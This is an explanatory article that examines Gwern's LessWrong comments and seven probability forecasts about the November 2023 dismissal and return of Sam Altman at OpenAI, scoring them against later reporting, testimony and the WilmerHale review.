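# Gwern's predictions about the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

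## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, and Gwern's part in the debate

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him agreed to give up their seats. The board gave the public almost no reasons for the dismissal at the time, so outsiders tried to work them out. One of them was Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who followed the affair in long comments on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers are strongly interested in the risks of AI. Gwern attributed the dismissal to a fight over board seats, and in March 2024 he added seven forecasts with probabilities.

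### A business under a charity's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Funders had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. By 2019 that expectation looked naive, because training large AI models took more computing power than donations would cover. The charity therefore set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

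OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. The charity's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, benefits all of humanity. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The charity's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

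Investors therefore bought a share of the profits but no say in who ran the business. Microsoft invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, could not vote out directors who they thought had blundered.

The bylaws of January 2016, which the charity sent to California's regulator with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors the charity's only members, so nobody else could vote them out. They elected the board and could remove one another, or any officer of the charity, with or without cause. Decisions took a majority, so a board of six needed four votes to act.

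Under those bylaws the members could also act in writing, without notice or a meeting, as long as enough of them signed. If those rules still applied in 2023, four directors could have removed the other two from the board and then, as the whole board, dismissed the chief executive before he knew that anyone was voting. OpenAI may have changed the rules by then. It must at least have raised the limit of seven directors, because the board had nine early that year.

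The board had formal authority over the whole company, but the chief executive ran the business. The outside directors had other work and relied on him for much of what they knew about the company. If they stopped believing him, dismissal was the only step they could take that he could not ignore. Critics said at the time that the board had milder options, such as warning him or appointing new directors to the empty seats. But a warning works only if it is backed by the threat of dismissal, and filling a seat took the same majority as removing the chief executive.

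In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its stated mission alongside profit. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, initially held 26% of the company and still appoints its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The old board

Three directors left in 2023, and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left in March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left after he entered the presidential race at the end of June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported.

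Hoffman's public reason for leaving was a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a competing chatbot. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman had asked him to leave and had been adamant about it. Several of Semafor's sources also said that Altman had been trying to add directors in recent months. If that account is right, Altman had himself helped to shrink the board to a size at which four people could remove him, whereas a board of nine would have needed five.

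The six who remained were three employees and three outsiders.

| Director | Position on 17 November 2023 | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Chief executive again, without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | President again, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Off the board, his future role at OpenAI under discussion |
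| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Still a director |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Resigned from the board |

### From 17 to 29 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman to ask him to join a video call the next day. The board reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that Thursday that she would take over. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

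In its announcement on the Friday, OpenAI (2023) said that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman was to stay on as an employee, but he resigned that evening.

In the fortnight after the board dismissed Altman for being less than candid, people on both sides ruled out possible reasons but did not explain what he had been less than candid about. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on 18 November that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", and that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, business, safety or security practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as its second interim chief executive, wrote that he had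 checked before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner (2023), on resigning, said the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work down. Lightcap was one of Altman's executives, Shear was the board's choice and Toner had voted for the dismissal, so their agreement carries some weight. It is evidence against the theory, popular that week, that the directors had acted because a secret breakthrough frightened them.

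The two sides negotiated over the weekend. Altman's side gave the directors deadlines to resign on Saturday and Sunday, and both passed. The talks reportedly stalled over who would replace the directors and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman. Meanwhile, Murati, who had replaced Altman, was trying to rehire him. The board replaced her with Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. According to KRDO, he promised to hire an independent investigator to report on what had led to the dismissal. RTÉ's *Timeline*, which drew on Reuters, said the directors also approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger and about leading OpenAI.

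Late on Sunday 19 November, California time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. (It was already 20 November on the east coast, so timelines disagree about the date.) On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a job for everyone, and alleged that the board had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". More than 500 people had signed early in the day, and Fortune soon reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had done so.

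The letter is good evidence of how little support the directors had inside the company, but weaker evidence of what the staff thought of Altman, because they also had money at stake. OpenAI had been a few weeks from completing a tender offer, in which employees could sell their stakes to investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale would not go ahead if the company fell apart.

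Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had been one of the four votes against Altman. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that morning (Good Morning America, 2023). His change of mind did not undo the dismissal, because Altman and Brockman were already off the board and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the four seats. They had the legal power to hold out indefinitely, but doing so would have left the company with hardly any employees.

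The next night, just after 10 p.m. in California on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under an interim board of three. Its chairman was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, whom the staff had suggested as a new director in their letter. The others were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay.

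Altman's return became official on 29 November. In messages OpenAI published that day, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission" during the crisis, and Taylor promised a larger and more diverse board, better governance and an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman told Axios that the new board's highest priority was to look at changes to the governance structure, including whether the nonprofit should stay in control. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. OpenAI summarised the firm's conclusions the following March.

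### Gwern's comments

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonym. On his website, Branwen says he writes about AI, psychology and statistics, and is best known for his writing on AI scaling (the tendency of models to improve as they get bigger), neural networks that produce poetry and anime, and darknet markets and Bitcoin. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, credits him with seeing the importance of scaling early and deeply influencing the people now building AGI. Branwen also has a long record of public forecasts with percentage probabilities.

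Gwern posted most of his comments on the crisis under "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend", a LessWrong post in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compiled what was known by 20 November. He kept adding to the thread as the press reported more, and he posted related comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of OpenAI's directors had ties to it. Gwern wrote that his comment on the Effective Altruism Forum had "gone a bit viral". By 22 November the software developer Simon Willison (2023) had copied onto his blog a paragraph in which Gwern argued that the removal of Toner would have led to "a full, perpetual board majority" for Altman. The explanation was therefore circulating among programmers and people worried about AI within a day of the settlement.

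Gwern worked mainly from press reports, and occasionally from details that people had told him privately. The thread opened after the dismissal, so it contains no forecast of it. The thread is a running commentary that mixes explanations of past events, loose expectations, and forecasts that give probabilities, sometimes within one comment.

Gwern's claim that Altman's move against Toner set off the dismissal is an explanation of a past event rather than a prediction, and later testimony and documents can show whether it is true. Journalists had reported the quarrel over Toner before he wrote about it, so they deserve the credit where later evidence confirms that part. Gwern added an analysis of how the board's votes added up and a view of what Altman wanted.

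In late 2023 Gwern wrote that he expected a certain discussion among executives on Slack, a workplace chat service, to be a top priority of any "genuine" investigation. A loose expectation like this may be shrewd, but it is nearly impossible to prove wrong. He gave no probability or date, and if the lawyers had ignored the messages, he could have replied that the investigation was not genuine.

In March 2024, by contrast, he put a 90% chance on Sutskever leaving OpenAI or taking a clearly diminished role by the end of the year. This forecast has a number and a deadline, and although "clearly diminished" needs some judgement, most readers would agree on whether it had happened. But one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since things with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. A better test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events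 occur, and seven forecasts are a very small sample for that. Gwern also published these numbers nearly four months after the crisis, as the WilmerHale review was ending, when Sutskever had been off the board since November and largely out of public view. A 90% forecast was therefore less bold in March than it would have been on the weekend of the dismissal.

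## Gwern's explanation of the dismissal in late 2023

On 21 November 2023, while Altman's return was still being negotiated, the New York Times reported that he had recently tried to push Helen Toner off the board. Gwern wrote that day that this explained everything, if you remembered how the board voted. Over the next month he added to his account as more reporting came out, and he eventually weakened one part of it. He still held that Altman had been trying to turn an evenly split board into one he controlled, and that his opponents on the board acted first.

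### Toner's paper and Altman's complaint

In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. One way is to send a costly signal, meaning a public commitment or action that will hurt the sender if they go back on their word. For instance, a chief executive who publicly guarantees customers' privacy risks losing business by breaking the guarantee.

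The paper used AI companies as examples and portrayed OpenAI less favorably than its rival Anthropic. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. Toner and her co-authors saw this delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he thought criticism from a director carried extra weight. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased the passage better, and that she had written it for academics and hadn't expected a wider audience.

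Gwern thought the complaint was a pretext. He reads papers from Toner's research centre but had not read this one, and when he looked at the page in question he found nothing remarkable. Other LessWrong readers were less sure. Some said that no board would tolerate a director who criticised the organisation in public. Others replied that plenty of nonprofits do, and that OpenAI's directors were responsible for a charitable mission rather than the company's reputation. Altman may well have been sincerely annoyed, but Toner's departure would have changed the balance of votes in the same way whatever his motive.

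### The vote count

Gwern assumed that the board was split three to three, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on one side and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo on the other, and based the rest of the argument on counting votes.

| Situation | Altman's side | Other side | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors, Sutskever with Altman | 3 | 3 | Neither side can appoint or remove anyone |
| Toner gone, Sutskever with Altman | 3 | 2 | Altman's side can appoint new directors |
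| Six directors, Sutskever against Altman | 2 | 4 | The other side can remove Altman and Brockman |

A 3-2 majority is fragile because one defection reverses it, but Altman's side could have used it immediately to fill empty seats. Two friendly appointments would have made the count 5-2, and Altman would have kept control by 4-3 even if Sutskever had later turned against him. This is why Gwern, in the passage that Willison copied onto his blog, described the majority as temporary at first and permanent soon after. Gwern added that both sides could work this out, and that this was why they had failed to agree on any new directors.

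In Gwern's account, Altman had missed that Sutskever was no longer on his side. Sutskever's vote gave the other three board members four votes in total, but only as long as he stayed with them.

There was independent evidence of a split. The directors had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should replace departed members, according to *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times report summarised by Willison. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was furious with himself that weekend for not making sure the board stayed loyal. So Gwern was not the only source for the idea that Altman thought in terms of factions.

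The claim that the board was tied is less well supported. The board had seven members until Will Hurd left in the summer of 2023, and seven people cannot split evenly unless somebody abstains. A 3-3 deadlock can therefore explain at most the last few months of the quarrel over new directors. Before that, the directors must have failed to agree for some other reason, perhaps because they did not want to force appointments through on a narrow vote.

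A LessWrong reader raised a more damaging objection, asking why Toner's allies needed to do anything so drastic. If the board was tied 3-3, a motion to remove her would have failed, and she was even safer with Sutskever secretly on her side.

Gwern replied that there would never have been a vote. Calling one would have been an open declaration of war, and Altman would have looked foolish if he had lost. Gwern expected him to wear Toner down instead. Altman could have collected complaints from executives, argued that she should not take part in a decision about herself, or waited for a newspaper to notice the paper (which Gwern thought he could easily have arranged) and then called an emergency meeting about the damage. Either Toner would have resigned, or D'Angelo or McCauley would have decided she was not worth the trouble. If they had all flatly refused, they would have shown Altman that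 they now regarded him as an opponent.

This is plausible, but the reader is right about the votes. Toner's seat was secure on paper, and Altman could get a majority only if somebody gave way under pressure. The best support for Gwern's view is that Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman on a Friday and was calling for his return by the Monday.

Other readers accepted that the directors had to act but thought they chose the wrong action. One argued that they should have removed Altman from the board and left him as chief executive. Altman would then still have had his job to lose, the reader argued, and would have looked disloyal if he led a staff revolt over a board seat. Gwern had argued in another reply that Altman reversed the dismissal within days from outside the building, and could have done far more with three months and a chief executive's resources. That is a fair point about the danger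 of leaving him in place, but it does not settle whether the staff would have rebelled over a board seat as readily as they did over his job.

Several readers said the directors' silence was harder to defend. Gwern suggested that the directors were afraid of being sued if they described private conversations. He also noted that, according to press reports, Emmett Shear had been unable to get a *written* account of their reasons, so they may have told him in person. The New York Times later reported that the directors' outside lawyer had advised them not to talk. This makes the silence easier to understand, but the employees still had to decide whether to sign the letter without hearing the board's case.

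### The Slack discussion

On 25 November Gwern added that a Slack discussion at OpenAI had triggered the dismissal two days later. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's leaders and staff were worried about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists". The association had become embarrassing after Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known follower, was convicted of fraud that month, and Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement. People at OpenAI discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, and one senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence".

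Gwern concluded that this had turned Sutskever against Altman. Altman had been complaining about Toner's paper, but Gwern thought Altman's executives had now revealed that the real aim was to get rid of people tied to effective altruism, giving Sutskever written proof that Altman had misled the board about his motive. The timing also fitted. If Sutskever changed sides on 15 November, the directors could have told Murati on the 16th and dismissed Altman on the 17th, about as fast as they could have moved.

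He used the same date to dismiss a rival theory about Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a research project that some OpenAI staff reportedly saw as a possible breakthrough towards AGI. He argued that the theory had nothing left to explain unless something had also happened with Q* on 15 November. This argument holds only if Sutskever did change his mind that day.

The newspaper reported that Sutskever was in the channel and quoted an executive who wanted distance from a movement. The passages that Gwern relied on do not show Altman taking part in the conversation, lying in it or planning anyone's removal, and they do not report Sutskever's reaction. Gwern admitted that he was missing the wider conversation. But by 3 December he was writing, in Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Sutskever had seemed to need screenshots of Altman "blatantly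 lying" about Toner before he would act. Another member, Yarrow Bouchard, could not find any such screenshots in the newspaper article or in Gwern's earlier comments, and asked where they came from. Gwern answered only that his comment of 25 November had covered it. That comment contains the inference but no evidence that the screenshots existed.

### Why the directors had trusted Altman

The most widely shared comment, also from 3 December, responded to the many people asking how the directors could have been so slow to see Altman as a threat. Gwern thought this got the history backwards. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, had been one of its first two directors, with Elon Musk, had overseen the creation of the for-profit company, and had voted for every later director. He had taken no equity. He had said that the board should be able to fire him, and had helped design a structure that gave it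 that power.

Gwern argued that someone who planned to seize control would hardly have begun by giving it away. Other companies owned by charities, such as Mozilla, do not impose such unusual terms on investors, and the terms had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The directors therefore had good reason to think Altman was sincere, and Gwern agreed, at least about the early years. In his account, Altman changed his mind once OpenAI was suddenly worth tens of billions of dollars, came to believe that the mission required him to be in charge, and quietly began to take back control. The directors found the change hard to see because it was recent and because everything they knew about him suggested he was sincere.

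In the discussion that Salter had opened, Ryan Carey objected that other people, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, must have helped to design the structure. He also argued that Altman had never knowingly handed a near-majority to people worried about AI, since they got one only when two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Gwern replied that he had seen no coverage describing Amodei in such a role. He also counted up past boards and argued that directors worried about AI had often been close to a majority. But his count depended on guesses about what Sutskever, Hoffman and others believed at the time, and he admitted that one of his lists had too many directors for the bylaws as he understood them.

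Wei Dai, whose question had prompted Gwern's comment, suggested other reasons why Altman might have given up power and then wanted it back. Perhaps the younger Altman had not trusted his future self, or perhaps looking cautious about AI had once brought him status and by 2023 moving fast brought more. Wei Dai thought that if the directors had asked themselves early on why Altman had given them power, they could have watched him more closely and prepared for a fight. According to the New York Times report that Willison summarised, the board also had a warning around 2021, when a group of researchers, some of whom went on to found Anthropic, asked it to push Altman out and failed. This makes Gwern's picture of trusting directors more believable, but it is harder to agree with him that they could have done little.

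### What later evidence supports

The reporting of December 2023 bore out the part about Toner. The New Yorker wrote that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing her, and that when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Time's sources said that in late October Altman falsely told one director that another wanted Toner gone immediately. The New York Times identified the director he had misquoted as McCauley. Most of these sources were anonymous and close to the old board, but both sides agree that Altman tried to remove Toner. Someone familiar with his view told the New Yorker that he accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, though he denied trying to manipulate the board.

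Both magazines also supported Gwern's explanation of the haste. Their sources said the four directors had wanted to take Altman by surprise because they expected him to work against them as soon as he suspected anything.

Gwern said the New Yorker had confirmed that the move against Toner caused the dismissal. A few days later, Time's sources said the episode "did not spur" the decision, but was one of several that had convinced the four directors they could no longer trust Altman. Gwern quoted this fairly but kept his view, because Time had not said what did spur the decision. He still thought the Slack discussion was probably what finally prompted the directors to act.

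News reports soon described other causes. The Washington Post reported that a small group of senior leaders had complained to the board that autumn about Altman's management, including that he set employees against one another. According to the Post, the complaints led the directors to review his conduct and were a major factor in the dismissal. Gwern had guessed that Murati might be one of the leaders who complained. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had taken concerns to the board and had also raised them with Altman in a memo.

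On 24 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever had recommended Altman's dismissal to some of his fellow directors in early October, citing about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives, and that weeks of private talks followed. On this timeline, Sutskever had turned against Altman about six weeks before the Slack discussion, and before the late-October approach about Toner that Time described. Gwern conceded that the Slack discussion "may not have been so important after all". He deserves some credit for conceding this in the thread where he had made the claim, but he had been confident about it for a month on thin evidence.

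Sutskever's testimony is stronger evidence against the Slack claim. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had also written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct at the request of the outside directors, and most of its screenshots came from Murati. So there were screenshots, but they were part of a much longer list of complaints.

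The same testimony supports Gwern's vote count. Sutskever said he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He had been counting votes, as Gwern supposed, and the departures of 2023 gave him the numbers. Gwern was therefore right about what made the dismissal possible, and probably about why it was so rushed, but he was wrong about what started it. The directors were already discussing Altman's removal when Altman moved against Toner, which gave them one more reason. Gwern's claim that Altman did this to capture the board is still an inference. It fits the numbers, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to confirm it.

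Murati testified in the same lawsuit in 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony supports the old board's general complaint about candour but has no bearing on Toner's seat. Musk lost the case. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, described the dispute as being about OpenAI's move away from its original form, so the verdict does not settle why the board dismissed Altman.

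Altman has a reasonable complaint about the procedure. *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes WilmerHale's finding that the directors never put their concerns to him before they voted. The firm also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever objected when Altman promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, and saw it as part of a habit of promising the same responsibilities to two people. Altman gave a more innocent explanation, saying that he ran OpenAI in a "dynamic" way and sometimes gave people leadership roles temporarily.

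### What Gwern forecast at this stage

Very little of this was prediction. None of the comments identifiable as Gwern's predicts that Altman would return as chief executive, either in the LessWrong thread where he set out his explanation or in the two discussions titled *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, which opened on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong on the day of the dismissal. He was also posting on Twitter, so he may have predicted it there. That would have been a respectable prediction but not an astonishing one. During that first weekend, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the prediction market Manifold as giving a 50% chance that Altman would get his job back.

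Gwern stated two expectations about the inquiry. One was that genuine investigators would check the Slack discussion for deleted messages and hold any deletions against the executives who made them. The published summary of the inquiry does not mention the Slack channel, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers looked at it.

The other expectation was easier to check. On 24 December he doubted that WilmerHale would finish before the tender offer closed in early January. He was right, since the sale went through and the review did not end until March. But the lawyers had barely had time to start, and few people would have expected them to finish a full inquiry within a month that included Christmas.

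## The seven numbered forecasts of March 2024

On 7 March 2024, the New York Times published its article on Murati's complaints to the board about Altman. Gwern, who had hardly commented on OpenAI since December, responded that day with a long LessWrong comment headed *An OA update*, arguing that the article meant Altman had won. The seven forecasts come near the end of the comment, and most of them follow from that conclusion.

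### How Gwern read the leak

The Times article also revealed that the WilmerHale inquiry was nearly finished, that OpenAI had apparently chosen its new directors, and that the old board had confronted Altman about his personal ownership of OpenAI's venture capital fund. Sutskever's lawyer told the paper that Sutskever had not approached the board about Altman. Gwern asked who stood to gain from giving this information to a newspaper just before the inquiry ended, and ruled out the possible sources one by one.

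Gwern inferred by elimination that the leaks to the Times came from D'Angelo and the directors who had lost their seats. Altman's side was on bad terms with the Times, and the story made it look bad. The lawyers were paid to be discreet. Murati had reacted with a panicked note to staff, and Sutskever was denying involvement. Taylor and Summers held two of the three votes on the interim board, so they could put whatever they liked in the report without going to a newspaper. D'Angelo and the former directors knew the material but did not control the report. Gwern reasoned that they were leaking because they expected the report to clear Altman and wanted to get their version out first.

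Gwern saw other signs too. Altman had become steadily more talkative on social media and had stopped boasting about how well his executives could run OpenAI without him. Gwern had also heard privately that the investigators were looking only at the dismissal and were not promising witnesses confidentiality.

The argument about the leak is clever but weak, because a reporter can build such a story from many sources with different motives, and former directors who expected a favourable report might still have talked. But Altman was likely to stay whoever had spoken to the Times. He had been running the company again for more than three months, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave without him, and the two directors overseeing the inquiry had joined under the deal that brought him back.

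The last column of the table shows the squared difference between Gwern's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Date | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman still chief executive on 1 June | 85% | Yes | 1 June 2024 | 0.0225 |
| Altman on the new board | 60% | Yes | 8 March 2024 | 0.16 |
| Sutskever gone or clearly diminished by year-end | 90% | Yes, he left | 14 May 2024 | 0.01 |
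| Murati gone or clearly diminished by year-end | 75% | Yes, she resigned | 25 September 2024 | 0.0625 |
| Full report not released | 85% | Yes, OpenAI released only a summary | Still true in December 2026 | 0.0225 |
| Serious chip-factory efforts continue | 75% | Disputable | No deadline | 0.0625 or 0.5625 |
| Microsoft's observer seat becomes a voting seat | 25% | No, Microsoft gave it up | July 2024 | 0.0625 |

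### The announcement of 8 March 2024

The next day, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and that Altman would rejoin the board. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

OpenAI also published a short summary of the findings. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

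That last phrase sets a low bar, because a board with broad discretion can reasonably dismiss a chief executive for misleading it even if his conduct does not make dismissal compulsory. The lawyers also concluded that the old board's announcement of 17 November, which called Altman "not consistently candid", had accurately recounted the directors' reasons, but the summary leaves open whether the directors were right about him.

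Gwern had predicted that the report would exonerate Altman. He called the summary's wording "less than complimentary" and complained that journalists were turning it into headlines about Altman being cleared. The Japan Times (2024) was more careful, reporting that the inquiry had cleared him of any wrongdoing that would have mandated dismissal. The headline on Gerut (2024), *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, stressed the loss of trust instead. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). This verdict is milder on both sides than "exonerate" suggests.

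Toner and McCauley did not consider the matter closed. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Altman said he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

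Gwern called the review a whitewash. He pointed out that OpenAI described it as a review of "the events concerning the November 17, 2023 removal", and thought that dozens of interviews would barely cover the main participants, let alone Altman's chip plans or his allegedly broken promises. But OpenAI also wrote that the lawyers had evaluated management and governance problems raised with the old board, and further issues they found themselves. OpenAI published no separate conclusions about these, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the lawyers examined them.

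Gwern's argument about confidentiality is weaker. He took OpenAI's announcement of a new anonymous whistleblower hotline to mean that witnesses had no such protection during the inquiry. The announcement is better evidence that the company had lacked a permanent hotline than of what the lawyers promised witnesses.

Gwern was least confident in the forecast about Altman's board seat. He explained afterwards that Altman would want the seat back as vindication and to secure his control of the board, but might not dare take it because it looked like such a blatant power grab. After the announcement, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum said that Altman's return had seemed a foregone conclusion.

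Gwern admitted he was surprised that the interim directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, all stayed, making a board of seven. He had expected them to finish their work and hand over to a new board. He suggested that OpenAI had not yet found enough suitable replacements, or had timed the announcement of three women for International Women's Day and was holding back other names. Taylor's team did tell reporters that more appointments would follow. None of the seven numbered forecasts covered the interim directors, so this mistake does not affect the score.

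### Whether a full report exists

Gwern gave an 85% chance that OpenAI would not release the full report, and warned that the forecast might be hard to judge because it would be easy to lie about. He assumed there would be a full report to release.

Others were less sure. While the inquiry was under way, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* treated whether the firm would write a report at all as a key unknown. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told the publication that publicly releasing the findings of an internal investigation is generally against a company's interests, which suggests that 85% was, if anything, a cautious estimate.

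Later accounts conflict on whether the lawyers wrote a report. OODA Loop wrote that they had submitted their report on the day of the announcement. OpenAI wrote only that WilmerHale had briefed the committee of directors several times and that the committee was releasing a summary. In April 2026, Tech Brew, covering a New Yorker investigation, reported that the inquiry had never produced a written report. This would fit OpenAI's wording, and journalists in 2024 may have used "report" for what the lawyers told the committee in person.

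If there was a hidden report, Musk's lawsuit was a likely way for it to become public. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal, though giving documents to the other side's lawyers does not make them public. Musk then asked the court to keep the review from the jury, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) largely granted his request. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation, because the court thought that letting them describe it would require a "mini-trial" about the investigation.

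The exhibits in that dispute were board resolutions, the press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. The absence of a report is only mild evidence that none existed, since OpenAI could have withheld one as confidential legal advice. No full report had become public by December 2026, so the forecast came true, though the reason may have been that the lawyers never wrote one, a possibility Gwern had not considered.

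### Sutskever and Murati

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, the day after the company presented its model GPT-4o. Gwern had given a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or have a clearly diminished role. But Sutskever had arguably met the second condition before Gwern wrote the forecast. The New York Times later reported that he never returned to work after the crisis, although a LessWrong reader said he had been working remotely. Fortune's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no part in directing Superalignment, the team he had led with Jan Leike to find ways of controlling future superhuman AI.

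Murati, by contrast, was still chief technology officer, and in May she presented GPT-4o to the public. Gwern based his 75% forecast partly on her note to staff about the Times article, which he thought sounded desperate. On 8 March he also noticed that OpenAI's announcement praised Brockman but did not mention her, and he joked that investors should get in touch because she would soon be looking for something new.

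She resigned on 25 September 2024. Altman said she had told him only that morning. Two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, left the same day, and Altman said that the three had decided independently. By May 2026 she was running another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Harrison Dupré.

Gwern reported that he had won a $1,000 bet on her departure against an AI researcher. He did not name the researcher or give the odds, so readers cannot infer from the bet how likely the researcher thought her departure was. But the bet suggests that at least one person in the field thought he was wrong. Gwern also wrote that many people at OpenAI seemed surprised when she left.

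Her departure does not show that Altman forced her out for helping the old board. He said she had wanted to leave while the company was doing well, and that any advance notice would have leaked. LessWrong readers found this hard to believe, and Gwern called it a face-saving excuse. The forecast covered only whether she would leave or lose standing, so it came true whatever the reason.

### Microsoft's seat and the chip project

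Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI. Gwern had set no deadline for an upgrade to a voting seat, but there was now no observer seat to upgrade. His 25% estimate may have been a little high. The press had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was not expected to offer investors seats on the new board, and the regulators' interest gave Microsoft a good reason not to want more formal power.

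The chip forecast is much harder to settle. Gwern put 75% on "serious chip fab/Tigris efforts" continuing. A fab is a chip factory, and Tigris was the code name for a chip venture that Altman had been trying to fund. Many people laughed at reports in early 2024 that he wanted as much as $7 trillion, but Gwern took the plan seriously because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft's support had helped Altman while he was outside OpenAI, but Gwern thought Altman would see that dependence as a weakness now that he was back.

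Altman could reduce the dependence without building a chip factory. OpenAI could design its own chip and pay a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC to produce it, or build data centres and fill them with other companies' chips. A chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, and needs skills that OpenAI did not have.
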